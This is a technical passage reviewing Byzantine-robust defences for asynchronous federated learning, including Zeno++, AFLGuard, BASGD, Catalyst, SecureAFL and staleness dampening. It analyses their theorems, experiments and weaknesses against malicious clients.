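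They also varied the settings and measured how long training took to reach a loss of 0.2. Larger values of ρ and k slowed training, while varying ε between 0 and 0.1 made little difference. This suggests that the length of v stayed large enough for most of that period to keep the threshold close to ρ/η. The range in which updates in every direction pass the check would matter later in training, if at all.

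On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, Zeno++ rejected only 10.1% of honest updates while training a small language model. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower rate than on CIFAR-10 to shorter delays and fewer attackers. Those differences cannot fully explain it, because Zeno++ rejected 49.4% of honest updates on CIFAR-10 with the same maximum delay of 10 and no attackers. The filter's settings also differed. With η = 20, ρ = 10 and ε = 2, the threshold is 0.5 − 2/‖v‖², which is stricter than on CIFAR-10 when v is long but admits every direction once ‖v‖² falls below 1.33. The paper does not report the length of v, so the lower rate may mean either that honest gradients agreed better with the reference or that the filter often admitted every direction.

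A server with clean data could also ignore the workers and train on those data alone. Xie and colleagues tested this server-only baseline with a tuned learning rate, and it performed badly on both the training and the test images. The server had 2,500 images, about half as many as each worker. Zeno++ did much better, so it was getting useful information from the workers and not just following v. Any defence with trusted data should at least beat the server-only baseline, because no malicious worker can affect that baseline.

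### AFLGuard: is the update close to the server's own?

AFLGuard, the method of Fang and colleagues, compares direction and length at once. The server computes its own update g_s on trusted data and accepts a client's update g if

‖g − g_s‖ ≤ λ‖g_s‖.

If g passes, the server applies it at its original length; otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged. As in Zeno++, g_s may be a few versions old, and in most tests the server recomputed it every ten iterations.

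The accepted updates fill a ball around g_s whose radius is λ times the length of g_s. If λ is below 1, the ball does not reach zero, so every accepted update points at least partly in the same direction as g_s. At λ = 1, an update of zero also passes. Above 1, the ball extends past zero, and the server also accepts reversed updates up to λ − 1 times the length of g_s. Fang and colleagues used λ = 1.5 for three of their six datasets and 1.8 for the other three, so an attacker can send −0.5 g_s or −0.8 g_s, respectively, and pass.

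Noise explains why such large values worked best. If g and g_s are equally long and at a right angle, the distance between them is √2, or 1.41, times their length. Noisy honest gradients often fall near that angle, so a λ of 1 would reject them, but a λ of 1.5 accepts them. For vectors of equal length, the largest accepted angle is 60 degrees at λ = 1, 97 degrees at 1.5 and 128 degrees at 1.8. AFLGuard at 1.8 therefore accepts many directions that Zeno++ would reject unless v was short.

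Fang and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.5 to 5 on MNIST with 20% of clients malicious. At 0.5, the error was large because the server rejected many honest updates. At 5, it was large under the adaptive attack and under one that multiplies a gradient by −10. The server accepts −10g at λ = 5 only if g is at most 0.6 times as long as g_s, so some clients' gradients must have been much shorter than the server's. At λ = 1.5, the server accepts any update less than half as long as g_s, whatever its direction, so it would have accepted the reversal of a gradient that short.

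Accepting short reversed updates does little harm while attackers send a minority of the updates. If honest updates equal g_s and two of ten equally fast workers send −0.5 g_s, training still moves in the right direction at 70% of its normal speed. But in the flooding example, the attackers send 71% of the updates. Of every 28 updates, eight equal g_s and twenty equal −0.5 g_s, and their sum is

8 g_s − 20 × 0.5 g_s = −2 g_s.

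The model moves backwards even though every malicious update has passed the test. At λ = 1.8 the sum is −8 g_s. If the attackers use the longest reversed update that passes, they need just over two-thirds of the updates to stop progress at λ = 1.5, and about 56% at λ = 1.8. This calculation is inferred from the acceptance rule. Fang and colleagues raised the malicious share of clients to 45% on MNIST and found that the error stayed close to that of unprotected training without an attack. However, they drew all client delays from the same range and did not test flooding.

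### What AFLGuard's theorem requires of λ

Theorem 1 of the AFLGuard paper bounds the distance between the model and the optimum x* "for any number of malicious clients". Fang and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The gradient of the expected loss has Lipschitz constant L, and the loss is μ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction.
- Gradient noise at the optimum rarely takes extreme values.
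- The noise in how gradients change away from the optimum is similarly well behaved.
- With high probability, the gradient on the trusted data has a Lipschitz constant of its own.
- All clients' data and the trusted data come from the same distribution, and g_s is always fresh.

If η is at most 2/(μ + L), then with high probability

‖x_t − x*‖ ≤ (1 − q)^t ‖x_0 − x*‖ + 4ηΓ(λ + 1)/q,

where

q = 1 − √(1 − 2ημL/(μ + L)) − ηLλ − 8ηΛ(λ + 1).

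Γ and Λ measure the error in the server's gradient. Both shrink as the trusted dataset grows.

The bound is useful only if q is positive, since otherwise its first term never shrinks. Even with unlimited trusted data, so that Λ = 0, this requires

ηLλ < 1 − √(1 − 2ημL/(μ + L)).

The condition becomes λ < μ/L at the largest permitted learning rate and λ < μ/(μ + L) at very small ones. Because μ is never larger than L, λ must be below 1 in the first case and below one half in the second. Intermediate learning rates give limits between these two. Fang and colleagues do not state this restriction, and all of their experiments violate it.

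λ must also be below 1 for a simpler reason. If it is 1 or more, updates of zero pass the check, so attackers who supply every update can send only zeros and keep the model from changing. No theorem that holds for any number of malicious clients could then guarantee progress.

Fang and colleagues ran one experiment to support the theorem. They generated 10,000 examples for linear regression, with a model of 100 parameters, and proved that such data satisfy the first four assumptions with L = μ = 1. AFLGuard was as accurate under every attack as unprotected training was with no attack. But the experiment did not meet all of the theorem's conditions. At the learning rate of 1/1600, the theorem requires λ to be below about 0.5, and they set it to 1.5. The theorem also assumes no delay, but the server refreshed g_s only every ten iterations.

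The 100 trusted examples were too few for the theorem as well. A lemma in the proof limits how large Γ may be, and for this regression problem the limit requires more than 358 trusted examples. With the paper's constants, keeping q positive requires over 750,000, however small λ is. Proofs of this kind often use loose constants, so AFLGuard doesn't need that much data in practice, but the theorem does not explain why the experiment succeeded. Larger models also need more trusted data to keep q positive, because both Γ and Λ grow with the number of model parameters in the paper's formulas, although Fang and colleagues remark that the required number of trusted examples does not depend on the number of parameters.

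The proof also treats every step as an accepted update. In the algorithm, t increases even when the server rejects an update and the model doesn't move. If all clients are malicious and send only updates that fail the test, the model stays at x_0 forever, although the bound implies that it approaches x*. As with Zeno++, the result can hold only if t counts accepted updates, and there is no guarantee of how many the server will accept.

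### How good must the trusted data be?

A common objection to this kind of defence is that clean, representative data are hard to obtain, especially in federated learning, where the server never sees the clients' data. Fang and colleagues reply that a small trusted dataset is affordable for a service provider. For example, they say Google could collect examples from its employees for its keyboard app, which learns to predict the next word from users' typing. Xie and colleagues suggest using the validation data that developers usually set aside, asking a trusted third party for data, or having a group of trusted workers upload examples with noise added to protect privacy.

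The tests support the reply on dataset size. On MNIST, Fang and colleagues varied the trusted dataset from 50 to 400 examples and found that 100 were enough for AFLGuard to resist every attack they tried. Training on the server's data alone gave an error of 21%, compared with 6% for AFLGuard without an attack, so the clients' updates reduced the error a lot. But Fang and colleagues used another 200 clean examples to choose λ, which for MNIST meant 20 of each digit. An operator repeating their procedure would need 300 clean examples, 200 of them drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data.

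Some tasks depend more than others on the trusted data being representative. Fang and colleagues skewed the trusted dataset by drawing a growing fraction of it from a single class. The table shows test error in per cent, first without an attack and then under the adaptive attack. HAR contains phone-sensor readings of human activities, and the colorectal set contains tissue images.

| Dataset | Defence | No skew | 50% from one class | 80% | 100% |
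|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AFLGuard | 5 / 6 | 6 / 7 | 6 / 10 | 11 / 12 |
| MNIST | Zeno++ | 5 / 7 | 8 / 10 | 55 / 88 | 88 / 90 |
| HAR | AFLGuard | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 9 | 12 / 54 |
| HAR | Zeno++ | 6 / 7 | 6 / 8 | 10 / 14 | 43 / 55 |
| Colorectal | AFLGuard | 18 / 29 | 22 / 33 | 32 / 51 | 34 / 62 |
| Colorectal | Zeno++ | 25 / 44 | 31 / 64 | 62 / 77 | 71 / 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | AFLGuard | 24 / 32 | 26 / 36 | 31 / 36 | 31 / 39 |
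| CIFAR-10 | Zeno++ | 32 / 77 | 41 / 82 | 68 / 90 | 90 / 90 |

AFLGuard tolerated skew much better than Zeno++ in most of these tests. Fang and colleagues conclude that AFLGuard does not need trusted data with a distribution similar to the clients'. This conclusion is too strong for two of the datasets. On the tissue images, AFLGuard's error under attack rose from 29% to 51% when 80% of the trusted data came from one class. On the phone data, AFLGuard did hardly better than Zeno++ under the adaptive attack when the trusted set was fully skewed. The comparison is also limited because Fang and colleagues describe Zeno++ as accepting any update with a positive cosine, which leaves out ρ and ε.

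AFLGuard had a surprisingly low error of 12% on MNIST when its trusted set contained only one digit. Such a set has almost no information about how to recognise the other nine digits, so the direction of g_s should be a poor guide. AFLGuard may have succeeded because at λ = 1.5 it depends heavily on the length of the update. Three of the five attacks in these tests produce very long updates: random noise with a standard deviation of 200, gradients multiplied by −10, and scaled-up backdoor updates. A simple cap on length might have stopped many of these without any trusted data, but Fang and colleagues did not include one for comparison. The PoiSAFL results fit this explanation, because that attack did little damage to AFLGuard until Pang and colleagues added the step that keeps malicious models close to the current one.

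The choice of trusted data also determines whose data the model can learn from. In the earlier example, eight workers have data that favour x = 0 and two have data that favour x = 1. If all ten are honest and equally fast, unprotected training settles near 0.2. If the trusted data resemble those of the eight, the two workers' gradients always differ from g_s by 1. AFLGuard with λ = 1.5 accepts these gradients only while the model is at least 0.67 away from 0, so the model settles at 0. Training with Zeno++ also ends at 0. If it starts at x = 4, Zeno++ accepts the two workers' updates until the model reaches 1, because both groups' gradients point the same way above 1. With its CIFAR-10 settings, it then rejects them between 1 and about 0.31. Closer to 0 it accepts them again, but it scales them down to the length of v, and the other eight workers' updates outweigh them.

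Perfectly representative data would not fully solve this. If the trusted data mix the two groups in the right proportion, g_s shrinks to zero as the model approaches 0.2, and AFLGuard's ball shrinks with it. As x falls from 4, the server stops accepting updates from the two workers at about 0.73 and from the other eight at about 0.33. Training then stops near 0.3, even though every worker is honest. The effect may be small in practice. Clients in the MNIST test also held different data, yet without an attack AFLGuard's error was only one percentage point higher than that of unprotected training.

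The trusted data must also be clean, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that AFLGuard may fail if the data are poisoned. An attacker who controls the trusted data can make the server reject honest updates and accept malicious ones, and adding honest workers would not help. Collecting examples from employees or a third party reduces this risk only if the attacker cannot contribute any. The server also has to replace the data when the task changes, because employees' messages from last year, even if clean, may be a poor guide to what the public types today.

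## Can late updates be collected and compared with one another?

A server without trusted data can still use the median or a similar rule if it assembles a set of updates with an honest majority. To build this set, it can wait for more updates, which slows training, or estimate the missing ones, which adds error. Keeping each worker's latest gradient is not enough by itself, as the three-worker run showed.

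### BASGD: a few shared buffers

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* introduces BASGD, in which the server waits for a fixed number of buffers, B, to fill. Each worker always uses the same buffer and shares it with other workers. With ten workers, numbered 0 to 9, and B = 5, workers 0 and 5 share buffer 0, workers 1 and 6 share buffer 1, and so on. Training works as follows:

1. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the average in that worker's buffer.
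2. The server sends the worker the newest model at once, so no worker has to wait.
3. When every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server combines the B averages with the median or trimmed mean, takes one step and empties the buffers.

Suppose every honest gradient is 1, while workers 0 and 1 are malicious and send −100. If each worker reports once, the five buffers hold −49.5, −49.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the median is 1. With only four buffers, they would hold about −32.7, −32.7, 1 and 1, and the median would be −15.8, halfway between the middle two values. Since f attackers can contaminate up to f buffers, an honest majority of buffers requires B to be at least 2f + 1.

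Flooding does not let the attackers reach more buffers. If both report ten times as often as the others, the averages in their two buffers fall to −90.8, but the other three buffers still hold 1. Honest workers 5 and 6 lose most of their influence because they share buffers with attackers. The protection would also fail if an attacker had accounts in three of the five buffers, because it would then control the median.

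Attackers can also leave a buffer empty. If workers 0 and 5 are both malicious and send nothing, buffer 0 never fills. BASGD therefore has a timer. If the server has not taken a step for Δ seconds, it empties all the buffers and divides the workers that have recently responded evenly among them. This works only if at least B workers still respond. All f attackers may be silent, so B can be at most n − f. Since B must also be at least 2f + 1, n must be at least 3f + 1, which means that, as before, fewer than a third of the workers can be malicious.

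### What waiting does to staleness and speed

The model does not change while the server waits, so the gradients in the buffers do not become staler. If ten equally fast workers report in random order, filling five buffers takes 11.4 updates on average, including an average of five to fill the last buffer. A gradient is then less than one version old on average, compared with nine versions in fully asynchronous training. But the server takes only one step for every eleven an asynchronous server would take. Averaging more gradients makes each step less noisy but does not fully make up for the missing steps.

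The effect of slow workers depends heavily on whether they share a buffer. Suppose eight workers report every second and two report every minute. If the slow workers use different buffers, their fast partners fill those buffers, and the server takes about one step per second. The slow workers' gradients are then about 60 versions old. If the slow workers share a buffer and the timer does not intervene, the server takes only about two steps per minute. The slow workers' gradients are then about one version old, but each fast worker computes about 30 gradients on the same model.

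The paper tested BASGD on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers. Without an attack, accuracy fell as the number of buffers rose. If the workers reported in random order, BASGD with ten buffers would have needed about 29 gradients per step. At that rate, it would have taken only about 11,000 steps in 160 passes through the data, compared with 320,000 for a plain asynchronous server. The run took 1,191 seconds with BASGD using the trimmed mean and 1,172 seconds with plain asynchronous training. Both methods processed the same number of gradients in those times but did not necessarily reach the same accuracy.

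Judging by these figures, attackers could also use delay to slow down training with BASGD. The server in this test took about nine steps per second, and the timer was set to one second. If three malicious workers had a buffer to themselves, they could have reported just before the timer ran out each time. This would have slowed training to about one step per second, and the timer would never have moved them to other buffers.

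### What BASGD guarantees and how it performed

BASGD's convergence theorem bounds the average squared gradient norm over T steps, assuming Lipschitz gradients, bounded sampling noise and true gradients with norm at most D. The bound is the sum of terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/√T and a constant A₁, which reflects the aggregation rule's error under attack when no update is late. Within the theorem's delay limit, late updates slow convergence but add no lasting error, so BASGD can carry a synchronous rule's guarantee over to asynchronous training.

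The guarantee is useful only if A₁ is small. The paper proves that A₁ is at most D² under a mild condition, but the assumptions already limit the squared gradient to D². A more general theorem gives an error bound that grows with the number of model parameters, and the paper calls this bound loose for large models.

Honest workers that exceed the delay limit also count as malicious in the theorem. With two attackers and two honest phones that are always too late, four workers count as malicious, so the server needs nine buffers. If there are ten workers and the attackers stop reporting, only eight remain to fill the nine buffers.

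A variant called BASGDm adds momentum, changing only what the workers send. After computing a new gradient g, each worker replaces its momentum u with μu + (1 − μ)g and sends u. This running average is less noisy than a single gradient, so honest updates agree more closely and malicious ones are harder to disguise. The tests used μ = 0.9, which makes the average go back about nine reports, so much of its content is older than the update's staleness suggests.

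In the tests, three or six of the 30 workers were malicious, and the server used 10 or 15 buffers. BASGD did much better than Kardam when attackers added noise or multiplied their gradients by −10. Two harder attacks used the latest gradients from all honest workers. "Fall of Empires" reversed the average of those gradients and multiplied it by six, while "A Little is Enough" shifted each number in the average by an amount meant to look like noise.

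Momentum made a considerable difference against these harder attacks. BASGD with the trimmed mean did slightly worse than Kardam on a language model without momentum, but when momentum was added, BASGD beat Kardam in every case except "A Little is Enough" with three attackers on CIFAR-10, where the attack was too weak to separate the methods. The malicious workers drew their delays from the same distribution as the others, so these tests did not cover flooding.

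### Catalyst: comparing updates from the same version

BASGD's median can combine gradients from different versions of the model. Catalyst, the method of Cox and colleagues, compares updates only if clients computed them on the same version, so staleness cannot make honest updates disagree. Catalyst adapts FLAME, a synchronous defence that groups clients' models by direction and keeps the largest group. FLAME then scales down any unusually large change, averages the models and adds random noise.

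Catalyst's server does this as soon as it has 2f + 1 updates on the newest version. With ten clients and f = 2, it waits for five updates. Clients that have already reported on that version must wait for the next one. When a slower client reports on an older version, the server stores the update and immediately sends the client the newest model. At the next step, the server regroups the late update with earlier ones from the same version. If the late update belongs to the largest group, it contributes to the new model with a weight proportional to 1/τ. In the tests, the server kept only the last five versions.

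The server accepts only one update per client for each version, so attackers can supply at most f of the 2f + 1 updates. But fast attackers can take part in every step. In the example, two attackers could supply 40% of the updates at each step despite being 20% of the clients. The defence also relies on honest updates being similar. If unusual data puts one of the three honest clients' updates outside the main group, the two attackers can form a group as large as the remaining honest one.

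The printed formula for the new model subtracts the late clients' progress instead of adding it, which would partly undo their work. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's formula for ordinary asynchronous training has the terms in the right order. The paper's comparison of methods also lists n > 3f for Catalyst, while its text gives 2f + 1 clients.

Cox and colleagues tested Catalyst with 40 clients, ten of them malicious in the attack runs. The table shows percentage accuracy after 750 seconds on MNIST and 7,000 seconds on CIFAR-10. FedAsync is asynchronous averaging without a defence. An asterisk marks runs that ended before the time limit.

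| Method | MNIST: no attack | MNIST: random updates | MNIST: gradient × −10 | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: random updates | CIFAR-10: gradient × −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync | 62.1 | 25.5 | 10.0 | 50.4 | 10.0* | 10.0* |
| Kardam | 92.0 | 48.0* | 36.0* | 64.8 | 10.0* | 10.1* |
| BASGD | 66.9 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 39.3 |
| Catalyst | 89.4 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 68.7 |

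Catalyst was the most accurate method under every attack in the table. It also did best against a backdoor attack on MNIST, where the trigger worked on 0.5% of test images with Catalyst, 12.7% with Kardam, and 34.4% with BASGD.

On MNIST, both Catalyst and BASGD were more accurate under attack than without one, probably because the runs without an attack used f = 0. By the paper's formulas, Catalyst then acted on two updates instead of 21, and BASGD had one buffer instead of 21. These runs therefore do not show how much accuracy the defences lose when they are prepared for ten attackers but none appears. An operator who cannot rule out an attack would have to accept that loss all the time.

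The MNIST comparison also ran for only 750 seconds. Clients took about 100 seconds per update on average, so each reported only about seven times.

Another test supports the use of late updates. Cox and colleagues adapted FLAME to act on the first 2f + 1 updates, which risks ignoring slow clients. This version performed worse than Catalyst when f was small compared with the number of clients, which leaves many clients outside the first 2f + 1.

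*AsyncFilter* (Kang and Li, 2024) groups updates by staleness rather than by exact version. The server collects a batch, predicts what updates at each level of staleness should look like, and uses the prediction to score how suspicious each update is. It then sorts the updates into three groups and rejects those it identifies as probably poisoned. This raised accuracy under attack by up to 7% on MNIST and up to 39% on CINIC-10, a larger set of small images. But a level of staleness may contain few honest updates. In the attack by Pang and colleagues, the malicious clients all reported with a staleness of 1 and could have formed the majority at that level if few honest clients were as fast.

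### dSTAR: acting on the first replies

A server can avoid stale updates by sending all workers the same model and ignoring late replies. *dSTAR* (Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock, 2024) averages the first k replies that pass a filter. The server computes a reference gradient on validation data, then checks each reply's distance from that gradient and inner product with it. It sets the thresholds for these checks using the median gradient of the first round, in which it waits for all workers. dSTAR therefore needs trusted data, and it discards any update that arrives after the first k accepted replies.

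Yan and colleagues simulated 25 workers, 35% of them malicious, with k = 8. A round took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 7.6 when the server waited for every worker. CIFAR-10 accuracy was between 91% and 92% both with and without attacks, while plain averaging without attackers reached 94.3%. The workers held random samples of all classes, so ignoring the slow ones did not remove any class from training.

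### SecureAFL: estimating the missing updates

SecureAFL, a method by Gao and colleagues, adjusts the model after each client's update without waiting for other clients. Its server checks the new update, estimates what the other clients would send for the current model, and takes the median of these updates.

SecureAFL checks each update using a Lipschitz factor, which is the change between the client's last two updates divided by the distance between the model versions on which it computed them. The server adds each factor to a list covering all clients and accepts the update if its factor is no higher than the list's 80th percentile. Kardam also sets its threshold from this factor, but SecureAFL tests the factor as well, so it avoids Kardam's mismatch. However, if the factors stay at similar levels, SecureAFL rejects about 20% of updates even without an attack.

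A client that reverses every gradient has the same factor as an honest client, because reversing both gradients does not change the distance between them. The filter therefore cannot catch consistent sign flipping, so SecureAFL relies on the median to resist it.

To estimate the update of client k, which last sent g_k for version x_old, the server calculates

estimate = g_k + H(x_t − x_old),

where H describes how quickly the client's gradient changes as the model moves. In the three-worker example, H is 1. When C's gradient of 4 arrives at second 9, the model is at −0.75. B's last gradient was also 4, computed at x = 4, so its estimated gradient is 4 + (−0.75 − 4) = −0.75. A's estimate is −0.75 too. The server does not correct the update it has just received, so it takes the median of 4, −0.75 and −0.75. This gives the true gradient, whereas the median of the stored gradients was 4.

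For a neural network, H is too large to compute, so Gao and colleagues approximate its effect with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses recent changes in the model and the gradients. They keep the last three changes. Their gradient changes are calculated from earlier estimates as well as received updates, so errors can carry over from one estimate to the next.

On Fashion-MNIST, the average error of the estimates was 81% of the true update's length between rounds 200 and 300 and fell to 59% later in training. An error of 59% can change an update's direction by up to 36 degrees.

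The paper's convergence theorem includes a lasting error of 4C times a sum of terms, one of which is the squared estimation error. The constant C comes from the analysis of the median, and the paper does not give its value. If C were 1, an estimation error of 59% would alone contribute about 1.4 times the squared length of a client's update, and the theorem would give little assurance that the gradient becomes small. The theorem also assumes limited delays and a cap on the size of every vector in the median, although the algorithm explicitly clips only the first update.

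### What if the history is malicious?

SecureAFL estimates a malicious client's update from that client's own past updates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates "remain adversarial", so they use the median. The median keeps the result within the range of the honest values, but that range may be wide if honest estimates contain large errors or the clients' data differ. The theorem requires f < (n − 1)/2 because the server may have only n − 1 estimates after rejecting an update.

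The paper doesn't make clear what happens to a rejected update. It says that the server estimates each client's update from the latest one the client sent, and it mentions no exception for rejected updates. If rejected updates are included, the filter keeps a malicious update out of one step, but the server then uses it to estimate that client's update in the next.

Gao and colleagues changed or removed each part to test its contribution, using 50 clients, ten of them malicious. The table shows error rates in per cent on Fashion-MNIST. The Min-Max attack moves malicious updates as far from the honest ones as possible without exceeding the largest distance between two honest updates. The last column shows how often a backdoor worked when attackers scaled up their updates.

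| Version | No attack | Sign flipping | Min-Max | Adaptive attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SecureAFL | 12 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 7 |
| Average instead of median | 12 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 36 |
| Filter without estimates | 17 | 20 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| Estimates without filter | 16 | 19 | 90 | 90 | 41 |
| Received updates ignored | 41 | 66 | 45 | 63 | 49 |

Every part appears necessary, but the filter has a surprisingly large effect. If rejected updates remain in the history, the filter changes only one of the 50 values in any median. That should rarely matter, yet removing the filter raised the error under the adaptive attack from 18% to 90%. One explanation is that the code also keeps rejected updates out of the history, which would protect later estimates too. When the server ignored received updates, the error was 41% even without an attack, which also suggests that the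 filter's decision affects the history.

If the server excludes rejected updates, its estimate for a client that keeps failing the filter relies on an increasingly old update. Honest clients that the filter rejects repeatedly would therefore have outdated estimates. An attacker could also send harmful updates that pass the filter and then stop reporting, and the server would keep producing estimates from those updates.

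### Does one vote per client stop flooding?

SecureAFL gives each client at most one value in the median, however often it reports, so sending more updates brings no direct advantage. In the flooding example, two attackers sent 71% of the updates, but they would supply only two of the ten values. Attackers can still gain in three other ways.

Attackers can manipulate the filter, because its list contains one factor per report instead of one per client. If they supply 71% of the list with gradients that barely change, the 80th percentile of the whole list is only the 30th percentile of the honest factors. The server would then reject 70% of honest updates. The attackers could instead send gradients that change abruptly and raise the threshold above every honest factor, which would let some of their own extreme updates through.

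Attackers also control how often the model moves, because each report makes the server take a step even if it rejects the update. Suppose all honest clients last reported at x = 4 on the loss x²/2, and the server estimates H as 0.5 instead of 1. The estimated gradient is then 2 + 0.5x, which is zero at −4 rather than at the minimum, 0. With η = 0.1, 27 reports from attackers would move the model to about −2 before an honest client corrected the estimates. This works even if the attackers' updates don't influence the median, because their reports alone make the server keep taking steps based on old information.

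The start of training is also a weak point because the server cannot estimate an update for a client that has never reported. Gao and colleagues do not explain how the server handles such clients after the first round. If it left them out, attackers who reported first could form a majority. When one of 50 clients is selected at random each round, it takes about 225 rounds on average for every client to report at least once.

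The experiments did not test any of these possibilities. In each round, the server selected a client at random and gave it a model up to ten versions old, so malicious clients could not report more often than honest ones. The updates were also fresher than they would usually be in a real system of this size. When 50 clients keep reporting to a server that updates its model after every report, the average staleness is about 49 versions, but in these experiments it was about five. Other tests raised the maximum delay to 50, which gives an average of only 25.

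SecureAFL also requires the server to store recent changes for every client. In the tests, it used 0.456 GB of memory and took 0.03 seconds per step on a network with 140,000 parameters, compared with 0.02 seconds for plain asynchronous training. With one billion parameters at four bytes each, storing three changes for each of 50 clients would take 600 GB.

The stored history also raises privacy concerns, because the server can use it to infer how a client's training develops. Gao and colleagues suggest adding noise or using secure aggregation, in which the server sees only the sum of clients' updates. But ordinary secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that SecureAFL needs for its filter and estimates.

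### Belisa: comparing what models have learned

Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* that comparing model parameters or successive updates becomes unreliable when clients have different data and devices. Their method, Belisa, instead compares feature representations, the internal values a model computes from its inputs. Two models with different parameters may still represent the same image in similar ways.

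A "feature fingerprint" measures how the representations of clients' models differ. The server computes these fingerprints using a reference model trained on public data, then groups them to identify and remove malicious models. It needs some inputs on which to compute the representations, but not a sample of the clients' private data.

Shen and colleagues tested Belisa on six datasets and five attacks. Under attack, its average test error was 0.42 times that of the methods they compared it with, and it combined models 12.3 times as fast on average. Belisa relies more on outside data than BASGD, Catalyst or SecureAFL because it needs public data. As with trusted data, attackers may be able to poison the public data, and some tasks may have no suitable data.

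## How much weight should a late or frequent worker get?

A server can give a doubtful update less weight instead of rejecting it. Servers usually do this to old updates, because an old gradient may point the wrong way for the current model. But this gives prompt updates relatively more weight, and a malicious worker can always be prompt because it doesn't have to compute anything.

### Dampening late updates

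Dampening multiplies each update by a factor Λ(τ), which is 1 for a fresh update and shrinks as staleness grows:

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηΛ(τ)g.

Two common choices are 1/(1+τ), used by an earlier method, DynSGD, and exp(−ατ), where α sets how steeply the factor falls. At τ = 12, the first gives 0.077. The second gives 0.091 with α = 0.2 and 0.0025 with α = 0.5.

Kardam dampens the updates that pass its two filters, multiplying each by a factor that depends on its staleness τ. Damaskinos and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with ten workers and no attackers. They drew the staleness from a bell curve with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. Training diverged without dampening. The model learned faster with a factor of exp(−0.2τ) than with 1/(1+τ), while exp(−0.5τ) slowed learning because it reduced many updates to almost nothing. In a second test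 with much staler updates, 1/(1+τ) did better than exp(−0.2τ), which had become too small.

These results may partly reflect the learning rate. Averaged over the staleness in the first test, the dampening factors are about 0.12 for exp(−0.2τ), 0.09 for 1/(1+τ) and 0.02 for exp(−0.5τ). Dampening shortened the average step by a factor of eight or more, and the methods with longer average steps learned faster. The comparison does not include an undampened run at a lower learning rate, which would have separated the effect of shorter steps from the effect of weighting updates by staleness.

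Kardam's convergence theorems give dampening little support. As an earlier section explained, Theorem 4 leaves an error that more training does not remove. Dampening affects only the terms that shrink. For a server that applies one update at a time, Theorem 5 puts these at the order of

μ/√(Tb) + χμ/T,

where T is the number of model changes, b is the batch size and χ is the largest value of τΛ(τ). The factor μ comes from the learning rate, which the theorems divide by Λ(τ) when there is one update per step. The server then multiplies the update by Λ(τ), so the two cancel and every update gets its full weight. For fully asynchronous training, the theorems thus describe a method without dampening. Only when the server waits for several updates does Λ change anything, by setting their relative weights within the batch.

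The bound also weakens when delays are long, because μ is the largest value of 1/Λ(τ) during the run. At a maximum staleness of 24, μ is 25 if Λ(τ) = 1/(1+τ) and about 120 if Λ(τ) = exp(−0.2τ). Without a limit on delay, μ is unbounded, although Damaskinos and colleagues present Kardam as not needing such a limit.

They also derive a condition under which exp(−ατ) should converge faster than 1/(1+τ), namely 1/e < α ≤ ln(τ+1)/τ. At τ = 12, this requires α to be above 0.37 and at most 0.21, which is impossible. The theory therefore does not explain why α = 0.2 won the first test.

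### Who gains from dampening?

Suppose ten workers report equally often, eight of them honest with τ = 12 and two malicious with τ = 0. The attackers send 20% of the updates but get 2 / (2 + 8 × 0.091), or about 73%, of the total weight under exp(−0.2τ), and about 76% under 1/(1+τ). Either share is enough to move training backwards if they reverse their gradients.

Kardam makes it easy for an attacker to get the weight of a fresh update. Its server broadcasts every new model to all workers, so an attacker can wait for the newest version and immediately reply with a forged vector. Each worker also declares which version it used, so an attacker can lie about it. The frequency filter does not stop malicious updates from getting most of the weight. With f = 2, it guarantees that at least three of any five consecutive accepted updates are honest, but if those three have τ = 12 and the two malicious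 ones have τ = 0, the malicious ones get 88% of the weight under exp(−0.2τ).

Dampening also makes flooding more effective and leaves slow honest workers with almost no weight. The table compares each group's share of the updates with its share of the weight, assuming every worker has its group's average staleness.

| Group of two among ten workers | Share of updates | Weight under 1/(1+τ) | Weight under exp(−0.2τ) |
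|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, reporting as often as the rest (τ = 0; the others have 12) | 20% | 76% | 73% |
| Malicious, reporting ten times as often (τ = 1.8; the others have 27) | 71% | 96% | 99.7% |
| Honest, reporting a tenth as often (τ = 81; the others have 7.2) | 2.4% | 0.25% | 0.000001% |

The last two rows can be derived from a worker's share of all updates. If that share is p, about 1/p updates arrive for each one the worker sends, so 1 + τ is about 1/p. The dampening factor 1/(1+τ) is then about p, and the worker's total influence is proportional to p². A slow worker already has less influence because it reports rarely, and dampening reduces that influence further. A worker that reports more often gains influence both by sending more updates and by having each one dampened less.

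This matters when slow workers hold data that nobody else has. In the earlier example, x = 0 is best for eight workers' data and x = 1 for the other two's, so the best model for all ten is x = 0.2. If those two are honest but ten times slower, undampened training settles near 0.024. With a weight of 1/(1+τ) it settles near 0.0025, and with exp(−0.2τ) the two workers have practically no effect. Slow phones may well belong to people whose speech or habits differ from those of people with fast phones, so an operator could lose a whole group's data even while accepting every update.

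### Counting updates instead of workers

Dahan and Levy give each worker a weight equal to the number of updates it has sent so far, and they do not dampen late updates. They do this because, as flooding shows, the share of workers that are malicious can be very different from the share of updates that are malicious. This difference can also favour the defender. If six of ten workers are malicious but the four honest ones each report ten times as often, 87% of updates are honest. The method covers this case but not the flooding example, where most updates are malicious.

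The server stores the latest vector from each worker and a count of the vectors received from that worker. When a new vector arrives, the server replaces the old one, raises the count by one, combines all the stored vectors and takes a step. It can therefore use robust aggregation without waiting for a batch, but it has to keep one vector per worker in memory.

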